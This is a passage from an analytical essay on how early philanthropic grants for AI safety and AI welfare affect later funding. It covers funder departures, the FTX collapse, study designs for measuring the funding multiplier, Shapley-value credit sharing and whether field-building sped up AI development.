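Replacement funders can leave too. The Navigation Fund has since passed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. McCaleb also founded Astera, so the donor may not have changed. But Manifund reports that the Navigation Fund once announced $20M a year for AI safety, which seems not to have materialised. Astera plans to spend more than $600M over ten years on the neuroscience of consciousness and intelligence. Some of that research may prove useful for AI welfare, but counting all of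 it as AI welfare funding would repeat the mistake of counting every nanotechnology grant as support for Drexler's machines.

#### The first company programme

Anthropic was the first major AI developer to set up a programme on the welfare of its own systems. It supported *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by researchers at Eleos, New York University and elsewhere, and hired co-author Kyle Fish to work on the subject. In 2025 it had Eleos assess the welfare of one of its models and gave some Claude models a way to end distressing conversations. It also hired the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had studied AI welfare at Open Philanthropy. Google DeepMind has since hired people to work on AI welfare too.

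This is the best evidence in AI welfare that early charitable money brought in money from someone else. The sums are so small that even one job changes M a lot. If the $300,000 that Eleos spent in 2024 led Anthropic to create a job a year sooner, at a cost to the company of $500,000, M would be about 1.7 from that job alone.

But Anthropic was already interested, since it supported the report before it came out. Fish and Carlsmith might have gone to work there anyway. The subject was also becoming harder for AI companies to ignore, because more users were treating chatbots as if they had feelings and more scientists were taking the possibility seriously. In May 2025, 22 of the 123 pages in the document that accompanied Claude 4 discussed whether the model might deserve moral consideration. Grants probably influenced who did this work and how carefully, but AI progress would have raised the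 question without them.

By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It had stayed out for less than 16 months, and the field had grown in that time. This is weak evidence that the field's growth is self-sustaining, because Good Ventures had so little money to withdraw and came back so soon. It is stronger evidence that a small subfield can find its first few million dollars without the largest funder in the area.

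Its funding may still be insufficient. Besides the $2.5M of projects on Longview's list, the Rethink Priorities team that studies digital consciousness had room for $2M more in 2026, according to the organization's *2025 results*, though part of that would go to its other research.

### Why arrivals look better than departures

Early funding seems to attract more later funding in the cases where funders arrived than in those where they left. This is partly because outside events, such as the anthrax letters and progress in AI, can bring in many funders at once and make earlier grants look like the cause.

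Departures are less open to this mistake because outside events seldom prompt donors to replace a particular foundation. In both nuclear security and invertebrate welfare, funding only partly recovered. Neither field collapsed, which is reassuring, but neither shows the large, independent pool of money that a high multiplier should have produced by the time its main funder left. Two cases are a small sample, though, and invertebrate welfare was so young when Good Ventures left that there had been little time for it to attract other funders.

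Some bias also runs in the opposite direction. A foundation that has succeeded in building a field may reduce its share gradually and without an announcement, and nobody will study the result as a departure. The foundations that supported the Hastings Center in the 1970s did something like this when they stopped making regular grants for bioethics. Well-known departures are more likely to involve fields that never found other support, so they may make early funding look less effective than it usually is.

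How much notice grantees get can also change the result. MacArthur's grantees had nearly three years and $30M to prepare. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees affected by Good Ventures' decision because it had come as an unwelcome surprise. If a funder leaves abruptly, an organisation may have to close before new donors who would have supported it have time to assess it.

The larger a departing funder is, the harder it is to replace. A single new donor could fill a gap of $5M a year in nuclear security. AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving for an even larger share of its philanthropic money than nuclear security did on MacArthur, and the sums are about a hundred times as large. If Coefficient stopped giving, the other AI safety funders would have to give about 60% more than they plan to just to replace half of the $1 billion expected from it in 2026.

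## How could the multiplier for AI safety be measured?

Nobody can observe how much other funders would have given to AI safety without the early grants, so researchers have to estimate it from comparable groups, such as applicants who just missed a grant or subfields that had no early funder. Comparing applicants is more reliable, because there are hundreds of them and only a few subfields. But the multiplier M concerns the whole field's income, and a grant can help its winner without increasing that income.

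### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a funder makes early grants in five subfields, and other funders' spending in each then rises from $1M to $4M a year. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole $3M increase would appear to come from the grants. But news about AI might have raised spending in a typical subfield to $2.5M anyway. If the funder chose subfields that were more promising than most, spending in each might have reached $3.5M without the grants. In that case, the grants added only $0.5M a year per subfield.

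Comparing the five with typical unfunded subfields removes the effect of the news, but the estimate is still $1.5M, three times the true figure. This error is larger when the funder is better at spotting fields that are about to grow.

A bigger sample doesn't correct the error. Lanahan and colleagues had 17,300 yearly observations of university fields and still didn't claim that federal money caused the other funding. They kept only fields with federal money in all five years, about 35% of the total. That was reasonable for their question, but it left out fields that had just gained or lost their first federal grant, which a field-builder would most want to know about.

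### Near-winners and near-losers

A scored grant round offers a fairer comparison, between applicants just above the cut-off and those just below it, as in the Dutch study by Bol and colleagues. For AI safety, a researcher would add up the later money that each applicant received from other funders and calculate

recipient's M = (near-winners' average − near-losers' average) / average grant.

This works only if nothing except the grant changes at the cut-off, which would not be true if, for example, a programme officer moved favourites above the line. The researcher needs the score and later income from all sources of every applicant, including those rejected. Even then, the researcher learns little about the strongest applicants, who might have found money anywhere. The method also misses donors whom the round attracts to the field in general, if they later support funded and rejected applicants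 equally.

More than ten years have passed since the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round, so there has been time for later funding to arrive, but the round had only 37 winners. If a third of them were close to the cut-off, the comparison would depend on about a dozen projects. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for the round, so its later grants to the winners don't count towards M, which excludes the field's largest funder from the calculation. The comparison would also be possible only if the institute kept the scores of the applicants it rejected.

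The Survival and Flourishing Fund is larger, with 115 recommended grants in its 2026 main round. Twelve part-time recommenders worked in three tracks, so a researcher would need each recommender's ratings, not just one ranked list. A more serious problem is that most unsuccessful applicants have already received some of the fund's money. About 40 people can approve quick "speculation grants" on its behalf, and Manifund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds received one. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would therefore mostly mean comparing larger grants with smaller ones.

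Some applicants in 2026 also missed out even though recommenders had backed them, because disputes about the process kept the fund's managers from arranging the grants. These applicants seem to have missed out by chance, which would make them an ideal comparison group. But if the managers dropped them for being controversial, other donors may have avoided them for the same reason.

A small round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, may be the best existing source of near-losers. It received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91 of them. In July 2026 it distributed $1M among 33 projects, an average of about $30,000, which left 58 endorsed projects without a grant. If the money went to the best 33, the funded projects were better on average than the unfunded ones, and a researcher would have to use the reviewers' scores to find the projects near the cutoff.

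### Sudden cuts in federal funding

Another approach is to study funding changes unrelated to a field's prospects. The best example is *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, in which Babina, He and colleagues used records of every research grant, and everyone paid from it, at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They found 61 federal programmes, each covering a narrow field, whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. They excluded programmes with large swings in funding in the two years before the cut, since those might already have been in trouble.

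They then compared about 1,300 people who had relied mainly on these programmes with 16,700 who relied on 210 programmes without such a cut. The comparison assumes that the two groups' outcomes would have changed in parallel without the cuts. The researchers found no differences between the groups before the cuts. They also looked at private companies in the same fields, which depend little on federal money. If the science had become less promising, these companies should have been affected too, but there was no immediate sign of this.

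After a cut, researchers' federal funding fell by about 28%, while their private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any. Their total funding fell by 14%. About 80% of the average researcher's money was federal and 13% private, so private funders replaced roughly 17 cents of each lost federal dollar. The fall in total funding implies that all non-federal sources together replaced about 37 cents. Both figures are rough because they apply average percentages to average shares, but they suggest an M between −0.2 and −0.4, meaning that federal money had displaced a little of the other funding. Lanahan and colleagues, by contrast, found a positive relationship between the two in the departments they studied.

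The programmes recovered within three years, but the affected researchers' federal funding stayed lower. All the effects came from researchers without a recent award, presumably because they needed new money during the gap. Affected researchers also became about 30% less likely to work at a university. A brief interruption can therefore remove people from a field for much longer than it lasts, and comparing a programme's totals before and after would not show this.

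This design doesn't detect private money moving between researchers. If a company moved a grant from someone in the comparison group to someone whose federal money had been cut, that didn't raise total private funding. Babina and colleagues also needed dozens of programmes with separate budgets. AI safety gets most of its philanthropic money from one couple, so it has few independent funding shocks to study.

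### The collapse of FTX

The largest such shock was the failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. FTX collapsed because of fraud, which had nothing to do with the prospects of AI safety research. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and hoped to spend between $100M and $1 billion in its first year.

By June the fund had spent $132M on 262 grants and investments (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Reuters). Its staff chose 25 of these, worth about $73M. Outsiders with budgets from the fund made another 168, worth about $31M. The remaining 69, worth about $26M, came from an open call that drew over 1,700 applications.

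About $32M went to AI safety between February and August, judging by the fund's public list. The grants included $5M to Ought for a research tool, $1.5M to a mathematician at Cornell for alignment theory and $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning safety. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* cites a New York Times count of more than $530M given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations, but $500M of that was an investment in Anthropic.

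#### What grantees lost

When FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't honour its commitments. Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, with a promised grant of $158,000 that hadn't arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, but he couldn't find any and left on 1 February.

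Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets a court recover payments made in the 90 days before a filing, which in this case meant payments made after mid-August. One student who had received more than $150,000 was trying to return it voluntarily. A lawyer told Howcroft in April 2023 that about a dozen recipients of between $100,000 and $2M had contacted him. None of the recipients he had spoken to had received a formal demand, but FTX had two years from the bankruptcy to make one. Grantees who set money aside in the meantime couldn't spend it on research, even if they eventually kept it.

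#### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding and judged the applications by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity. It lists $753,162 for individuals who needed help with career changes. It lists replacement grants to organisations among its other grants, so the total is harder to work out.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas it shared with the Future Fund and raised its standards. It estimated that only about 40% of the money it had given in these areas over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. It lifted the pause early in 2023, but its grants on catastrophic risks hadn't increased much by the end of that year (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). It was mainly hiring staff to make more grants later. Open Philanthropy,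 the largest remaining funder, therefore seems to have replaced only part of the lost money in the first year.

There is also some evidence of crowding out. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars. When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy more than halved its forecast of philanthropic money for catastrophic risks. Berger gives this as a reason for moving more of Open Philanthropy's own money towards those risks. If so, Open Philanthropy had been giving less to them because it expected the Future Fund to give.

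#### What the collapse can show

For the field as a whole, too many other things happened at once to isolate the multiplier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which made donors more interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy's assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and had recovered half of the loss by March 2024. The Future Fund had also existed for only nine months, so its grants had little time to attract other donors before it closed.

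Comparing the fund's own grantees with each other would be more useful. All of them had passed its review, but some had received their money by mid-August and others were still waiting in November. If payment timing was unrelated to project quality, a researcher could compare what the two groups later raised from other funders. The fund may have approved its favourites first, so it would help to compare only projects approved within a few weeks of each other. The researcher would need approval and payment dates from the bankruptcy records or the grantees. Other funders deliberately helped those who had lost money, so the result would partly reflect an emergency response that wouldn't follow an ordinary rejection.

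The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals, may also provide a test. Its public database lists grants worth $5–6M a year through 2024 but only $1.2M for 2025, though late entries may raise that figure. Its departing managers attributed its closure in 2026 partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects, a cause that has little to do with the quality of the applicants. A researcher could compare people whose grants ended in 2023, when they could apply for another, with people whose grants ended in 2025.

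### A weighted average of unfunded subfields

Economists often study a single funded region or country by building a "synthetic control", an average of unfunded ones, weighted so that it follows the same path as the funded one before the funding arrived. The same could be done for a subfield. In the invented example below, the average is half subfield A and half subfield B. The figures exclude the early funder's own grants.

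| Other funders' spending | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded subfield | $1.0M | $1.4M | $1.8M | $4.5M |
| Subfield A | $0.5M | $0.6M | $0.7M | $1.0M |
| Subfield B | $1.5M | $2.2M | $2.9M | $5.0M |
| Average of A and B | $1.0M | $1.4M | $1.8M | $3.0M |

If the early grant came at the end of year 3, its estimated effect in year 6 is $1.5M. Adding up the gaps for all later years and dividing by the grant gives M.

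The method assumes that whatever changes the average funding of A and B would have changed the funded subfield's funding in the same way. This is hard to believe in AI safety, because a discovery or a scandal can affect one subfield but not the others. The method also assumes that the grant doesn't affect A and B. If a donor moves $1M from A to the funded subfield, the funded subfield gains $1M and the average falls by $0.5M. The method would then give a gain of $1.5M, even though the field as a whole has gained nothing.

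Researchers would need several years of consistent spending data from before the grant to match the subfield with comparable ones. New subfields have no earlier spending to match on. Current data are also too coarse. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund's Trace database records about $47M of giving but itemises only 9% of it, so most of that money can't be assigned to a subfield.

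### Following people and money

A researcher could instead trace the links between an early grant and later funding. She would list the people the grant supported, then record the later grants they received and the funders named in their later papers. She would then compare the money that has a documented link to the early grant with the money that doesn't. Treating the linked money as an effect of the early grant would mean assuming that it wouldn't have come otherwise, which is seldom a safe assumption.

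Tracing is still a good way to break down large totals. Halcyon Futures, which starts and funds new organisations in AI safety and related areas, reports that it has launched 30, which together have raised $500M in follow-on funding. Dividing the $500M by what Halcyon spent would give a gross ratio. A list of who provided the money would show how much came from Coefficient Giving or other funders already supporting similar work, and how much from investors who expect a profit.

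The records needed for tracing are incomplete. Even with tax data and a list of everyone paid from a research grant, Babina and colleagues could match people only to biomedical papers. AI safety researchers often work outside universities and publish informally, without naming a funder. Tracing also misses donors who become interested after reading a grantee's report and then support someone else.

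### Asking later funders why they came

Interviews could find such donors. Manifund lists only thirteen main funders, so an interviewer could speak to all of them, along with outsiders such as the Packard Foundation. Before mentioning any early grant, she should ask each funder what made it consider AI safety. She should then ask what it would have done if a particular organisation hadn't existed. Funders who considered the field and stayed out are just as important, because they can say whether existing donors put them off.

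This method relies on people imagining what they would have done without the early grants, so it works only if they know why they acted and say so honestly. Suppose a funder gives $10M a year and estimates a 70% chance that it would have entered the field anyway. The early grants then get credit for $3M a year. If the honest estimate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the credit ranges from $5M down to $1M a year.

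Documents from the time are better evidence than memories. Accounts differ on why Open Philanthropy entered AI safety. One credits the Puerto Rico conference, while Berger credits the size of the risk. Internal notes from 2014, before the conference, might show whether Open Philanthropy had already decided to fund AI safety. Even good documents won't record slow influences, such as a general impression that serious people now work on a subject.

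### Why a handful of subfields can't settle it

Suppose a foundation gives $2M to each of five subfields and nothing to five similar ones. Suppose also that other funders' spending over the next five years varies between subfields for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $20M. This assumption isn't extreme, given that Coefficient made a single grant of $160M in 2026.

If M is 1, each grant brings in $2M. If M is 5, it brings in $10M. The study therefore has to detect a difference of $8M. The standard error of the difference between two groups of five is

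$20M × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ $12.6M,

or 6.3 when divided by the $2M grant to put it in units of M. If the estimate came out at 5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −10 to 20. That includes strong crowding out as well as a multiplier that would justify almost any grant. If M really were 5, the study would have less than one chance in ten of ruling out 1.

For an 80% chance, a common rule of thumb gives the number of subfields needed in each group:

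n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (20 / 8)² = 100.

AI safety doesn't have 200 subfields by any sensible count. Good data on earlier trends might halve the unexplained variation, which would reduce the number needed to 25 in each group. Even without that reduction, raising the grants to $5M per funded subfield would make 16 in each group enough, but the grants would cost $80M in total and the foundation would have to withhold funding from 16 other promising subfields for five years.

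### When the winner gains and the field doesn't

Studies of applicants can have much larger samples, but they measure only how a grant affects its recipient's later funding. Suppose 40 equally good applicants compete for 20 grants of $100,000. Other AI safety funders have $10M to divide among all 40, and they favour people who already have a grant. Winners later receive $300,000 each from these funders, and losers receive $200,000 each. Dividing the $100,000 gap by the $100,000 grant gives a recipient's M of 1.

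But the other funders spend $10M whoever wins. Without the grants, each applicant would have received $250,000, so each winner gained $50,000 and each loser lost the same amount, which makes M zero for the field as a whole. Comparing winners with losers can also understate M. If the grants persuade a new donor to give $50,000 to each of the 40 applicants, the gap between winners and losers doesn't change, although the field has gained $2M.

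Looking at where the later money came from would reduce the first error, because money from outside AI safety is more likely to be new to the field. If only $30,000 of the $100,000 gap came from universities and general science foundations, 0.3 would be a better estimate of M than 1.

A more direct check would be to vary how many applicants win in different subfields. If losers raise less money where more of their rivals have won, the grants are partly redirecting money that the losers would otherwise have raised. The small number of subfields also limits this test, so it could detect strong displacement but probably not modest displacement.

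### The most informative study now

The best study available now would use a lottery to choose among borderline applicants and record the sources of all their later funding. Funders would still accept the strongest applicants and reject the weakest, and would draw lots only among those the evaluators couldn't separate. The lottery's winners and losers would therefore differ only by chance. Funders would lose little, because they had no good reason to prefer one borderline applicant to another.

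BlueDot Impact and Lightcone Commons are well placed to run it. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, and Lightcone Commons hopes to hold a round every month. Together they could build a large sample within a few years. BlueDot's grants for career changes would also help measure the talent multiplier, since a researcher could see how many borderline applicants who were turned down entered the field anyway.

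A pilot could start now with the grantmaking.ai applicants. If their later funding from others has a standard deviation of $200,000, comparing the 33 winners with the 58 endorsed applicants who lost gives a standard error of about $44,000, or 1.4 in units of M. If the two groups are comparable, the study would have about an 80% chance of distinguishing a recipient's M of 1 from an M of 5. Distinguishing 0 from 1, which matters more for most decisions, would require about 700 applicants in each group. A single project that raised $5M could distort the averages, so the study should also report how many applicants raised any later funding.

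Interviews should accompany the lottery. Whenever an applicant raised money from a new funder, the researcher would ask what that funder would otherwise have done with the money. The answers would help turn the recipient's M into an estimate for the field. These interviews would miss newcomers who supported nobody in the sample, so the separate interviews with the main funders would still be needed.

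Funders would have to keep the following records.

| Record | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|
| Every application, including rejected ones, with permission to follow up | To find the near-losers |
| Each evaluator's scores before any discussion, and the result of the lottery | To check that borderline winners and losers were alike |
| Dates of approval and of each payment | To know what came first |
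| Other money the applicant had or was seeking | To separate new funding from funding already on its way |
| The original donor behind each pooled grant | To avoid counting an early funder's own money |
| The funder's planned AI safety budget before each round | To see whether a grant enlarged the budget or only moved money within it |
| Dated copies of the public grant list | To notice later changes |

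Dated copies of public grant lists matter because the lists keep changing. Manifund found that the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97M to $85M within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient had changed the dates or categories of some grants. A researcher's count of early spending would therefore have depended on when they downloaded the list.

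## What has to be subtracted from the multiplier?

Even a perfectly measured M would probably overstate the good that early funding did. Later donors would otherwise have spent their money on something else, and several early funders may claim credit for the same dollar. M also leaves out any people or money that early spending sent towards building more powerful AI. The first two deductions can shrink a multiplier a lot. The last could make early field-building harmful on balance, though whether it does depends on a ratio that people can only guess.

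### What the money would otherwise have done

Since 2017, GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, has explicitly estimated its effect on other funders. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses "leverage" to mean causing others to spend money on a programme, and "funging" (from "fungibility") to mean replacing money they would have spent on it anyway. These are crowding in and crowding out within a single programme.

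GiveWell explains its method with an invented charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The charity's spending causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. There are three ways to work out the cost per life saved.

| Method | Calculation | Cost per life |
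|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs in full | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10.00 |
| Count half of the government's costs, because its other option was half as good | $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | $5,000 / 750 | $6.67 |

GiveWell used the first method in 2011 and has used the last since 2017. If the government's other option would have saved 500 lives, the last method also gives $10 per life, because the charity's $5,000 saves only 500 additional lives. The charity still moved $5,000 of the government's money, but this did no good, since each dollar would have saved as many lives where it was.

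The same reasoning works for a field. Let v be the good that a dollar does in the field and u the good it would have done elsewhere. If neither changes with the amount spent, an early dollar does

v + M × (v − u)

of good in total. Dividing by v gives 1 + M × (1 − u/v), which measures the total in units of one dollar spent in the field.

| Value of the other use (u/v) | Total if M is 2 | Total if M is −0.5 |
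|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

If the other use is equally good, M makes no difference. A funder that draws two dollars away from something better can cancel the good its own dollar did. Crowding out also matters less as u rises, because the displaced donors do something useful with their money.

#### Malaria in Nigeria and Togo

GiveWell applies this to a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) puts the chance that another large malaria funder would pay if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo, or about −0.2 and −0.65 in the terms used for M. GiveWell estimates that the main alternative funder's money would do about 14% as much good if spent elsewhere. The deduction is therefore roughly 0.20 × 0.86 = 17% in Sokoto and 0.65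 × 0.86 = 56% in Togo.

On these figures alone, a dollar would do 1.9 times as much good in Sokoto as in Togo. GiveWell's full estimates, as multiples of the value of giving people cash, are about 30 for Sokoto and 11 for Togo, a ratio of 2.7. The programme is the same in both places, and much of the difference comes from how other funders behave.

When a reader asked why the chance was 20% rather than 5% or 80%, a GiveWell employee replied that such figures are necessarily subjective guesses. These guesses can also go out of date quickly. One of the malaria funders that might have stepped in was a US government programme, and GiveWell describes how the United States froze and cancelled much of its foreign aid from January 2025.

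GiveWell looks back at programmes it declined to see whether anyone else paid for them. It found that other funders had paid for some of the bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation considered but didn't fund, so in 2017 it cut its estimate of that charity's cost-effectiveness by about 20%. In the same update, the adjustment for other funders doubled the estimate for a deworming charity, because governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the programme's costs and would mostly have used those resources less well otherwise. AI safety funders could check their own declined applications in the same way.

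GiveWell's model covers only the short term. It doesn't estimate the chance that a new programme proves effective and a government takes it over years later. Field-builders usually hope for this outcome, so GiveWell's method is more useful for valuing later money than for predicting how much will come.

#### Which later money is worth most

The deduction for AI safety depends on who the later donors are. If a technology company pays for safety research with money it would have spent on advertising, u is probably close to zero. But a philanthropist who comes to AI safety through Longview might otherwise have paid for work on pandemics or nuclear weapons, which Longview also recommends. Suppose M is 2, with one later dollar from a company (u/v = 0.1) and one from such a philanthropist (u/v = 0.8). Together they are worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 dollars to the early funder.

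Rethink Priorities' *Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving*, the announcement of a 2026 webinar held with Coefficient Giving, warns that "money moved" can overstate an adviser's contribution. If the donor would otherwise have given the same amount to an equally effective charity, the adviser didn't cause the good the donation did. The $60M that Longview directed in 2025 is a "money moved" figure.

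The people a field recruits could also have done other useful work. One commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Another answered that two doctors with strong backgrounds in public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their work may well be exceptional, but an estimate of the multiplier should subtract what their patients lost. The loss is much smaller when the recruit is someone like Neel Nanda, who might otherwise have joined a trading firm.

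### When two funders claim the same result

Suppose a project worth 30 units of good fails unless two funders both support it. Each can truthfully say that the world would be 30 units worse off without its grant. Their claims add up to 60 units, although the project produced only 30.

Counting the same later funding twice also inflates multipliers. Suppose two foundations each give $1M to start a training centre, neither grant is enough alone, and the centre attracts $3M from governments. Each foundation can report that its $1M brought in $3M of public money, an M of 3. But together they spent $2M, so their joint M is 1.5. Adding up the two reports would give $6M of government money, when governments gave only $3M.

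The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives claims that always add up to the total. Each party gets the average, over every order in which the parties could have joined, of the amount it adds when it joins:

A's share = average over all orders of (value with A and those before A − value with only those before A).

Funders A and B can join in two orders. Whichever joins first adds nothing, and the other then adds 30, so each adds an average of (0 + 30) / 2 = 15. For the two foundations, the same calculation gives $1.5M each and an M of 1.5.

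#### Sempere's argument

Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that philanthropists should use Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors, instead of counterfactuals, which can give too much credit or too little. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so neither gets any counterfactual credit. The Shapley value gives them half each. Two AI safety funders who would each have rescued the same organisation are in the same position. The organisation needs one of them to pay, but whichever does gets no counterfactual credit, because the other would have paid instead.

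Sempere's more important claim is that counterfactuals lead to worse decisions. In the two-funder example, suppose each funder could instead run its own project worth 20. If each expects the other to join the shared project, joining has a counterfactual value of 30, which is more than 20, so both join and produce 30 in total. By Shapley values, each funder's share of the shared project is worth only 15, so each runs its own project and they produce 40 in total.

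He also shows how to combine this with leverage. If a bednet charity's $1M commitment draws in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would have spent on something half as valuable, the charity's counterfactual impact is worth $1.2M and its Shapley value is $1.1M. If the foundation's alternative was as valuable as bednets, the charity gets no credit for the $400,000 under either method.

#### The case for counterfactuals

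The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Sempere that a donor deciding what to do should often look only at the counterfactual. Suppose B has already paid for its half of the shared project and can't get the money back. A can now add 30 units by paying for the other half, or 20 by going alone. If A simply compares Shapley values, which are 15 for the shared project and 20 for going alone, it goes alone and the world loses 10 units.

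Ord pointed to Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, which argues against the idea that each person should count a share of the total benefit. In one of Parfit's examples, four people must stand on a platform to lift 100 miners out of a flooding shaft. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. All 110 people live if you go elsewhere, but ten die if you join the platform, even though your quarter share of the 100 miners would be 25. A funder who joins a grant round that would have filled anyway makes the same mistake.

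Defenders of the Shapley value say that this misapplies it. Once B's payment is fixed, only A is still deciding, and with a single party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value. That seems right, but it means accepting most of Ord's point, because the donor first has to work out whose decisions are still open. Defenders also say that large funders deal with each other year after year, so few decisions are really closed. If A always waits for B to commit and then picks the best remaining option, B will start to wait as well.

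Counterfactuals seem the better basis for a decision, as long as the funder accounts for how others will react. In Sempere's example, the funders reach the bad result because neither knows the other's plans, and one conversation would get them to 40. There are only about a dozen main AI safety funders, and they can talk to each other. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for adding up what several funders have achieved without double counting.

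Even then, the answer depends on how many parties the evaluator counts. Sempere imagines a small non-profit that spends $100,000 on reminders and gets another 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government that supplies the vaccines counts as one party, the non-profit's cost is $0.40 per vaccination. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the cost is $2.20. AI safety has no natural list of parties either. A researcher's career may have needed a funder, a course, a mentor, an employer and a friend, and each added party reduces the funder's share of the credit.

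Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that Shapley values can in principle handle projects that achieve nothing until enough people join. But they argue that the method needs far more information than donors in aid and development ever have. Donors would have to know what every combination of funders would have produced, when even the counterfactual for a single funder is hard to estimate.

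### People and money that speed up AI

Most deductions only make a multiplier smaller, but counting the AI companies that field-building may have helped create could make it negative. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic resulted, loosely speaking, from capacity-building on existential risk. The commenter wasn't sure whether those companies should count, but said that if they do, the work "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

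DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have links to early concern about AI. DeepMind's founders reached the investor Peter Thiel through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised in 2010. Tallinn, one of the first AI safety donors, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year he gave the Future of Life Institute $10M. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

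If these companies brought dangerous AI closer, their founding may have done more harm than all the safety grants did good. But critics, like field-builders, have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI and might have found another investor. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and Google would have had strong commercial reasons to pursue AI regardless of what Yudkowsky wrote. Early concern may have changed who leads the industry more than how fast it moves.

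#### Bergal's and Habryka's replies

Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity-building for speeding up the companies should also credit it with the whole movement that worries about catastrophic risks. Her intuition is that the world would be worse off if neither had happened. She doubts that AI would have arrived late enough to give society useful time to prepare, and thinks people would instead have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. She also expects future capacity-building to speed up AI much less, because so much money and interest now flow into AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

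Invented numbers can show when her argument holds. Suppose that without early field-building, powerful AI would arrive in ten years and 100 people would work on safety throughout, for a total of 1,000 researcher-years. With early field-building, AI would arrive in nine years and 1,000 people would work on safety, for a total of 9,000. The total would stay above 1,000 as long as the movement brought AI forward by less than nine years. But this calculation ignores the value of the lost year to governments, courts and the public, who could also have used it to adapt. A critic would say that this year matters more than anything the researchers do.

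Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, is less confident than Bergal. He doesn't think it's obvious that the work has been strongly harmful, even if one counts the companies, but he finds it quite plausible. Like her, he says one must count the benefits as broadly as the harms. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI out of altruism, and is one of the few places people turn to learn what to do about it. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration.

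He mainly objects to averaging, because he believes some capacity-building is predictably extremely good and some predictably extremely bad. His rough test is whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. If he is right, a single multiplier for all field-building would be almost meaningless, because it would average helpful programmes with harmful ones.

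#### Eight to one

The same worry applies on a smaller scale to training programmes, whose alumni may go into capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more powerful). In *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023), MATS director Ryan Kidd listed this among the common criticisms of such programmes and called the concerns real and important.

Kidd now reports, in a comment on Bergal's post, that MATS alumni work in safety and capabilities roles at a ratio of about 8 to 1. The earlier *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found a ratio of about 56 to 1, with 78% of 72 respondents working on alignment and one person (1.4%) on capabilities. An erratum adds two more alumni in capabilities work who answered too late for the statistics. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and people who had left safety may have been less keen to answer. Kidd's data are also more recent, so some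 alumni may have changed roles since the survey. The lower ratio seems safer to use.

Kidd also gave his estimate of the ratio at which the effects cancel. He puts it at about one new safety researcher to 100 capabilities researchers, though he thinks one to ten "isn't crazy". On that view a single safety researcher makes up for the harm of 100 people working on capabilities. If h is the harm one capabilities researcher does, relative to the good one safety researcher does, and r is the number of alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the share of the good that remains is

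1 − h/r.

| Harm of one capabilities researcher (h) | Left at 8 to 1 | Left at 56 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (Kidd's estimate) | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 8 | 0% | 86% |
| 100 | −1,150% | −79% |

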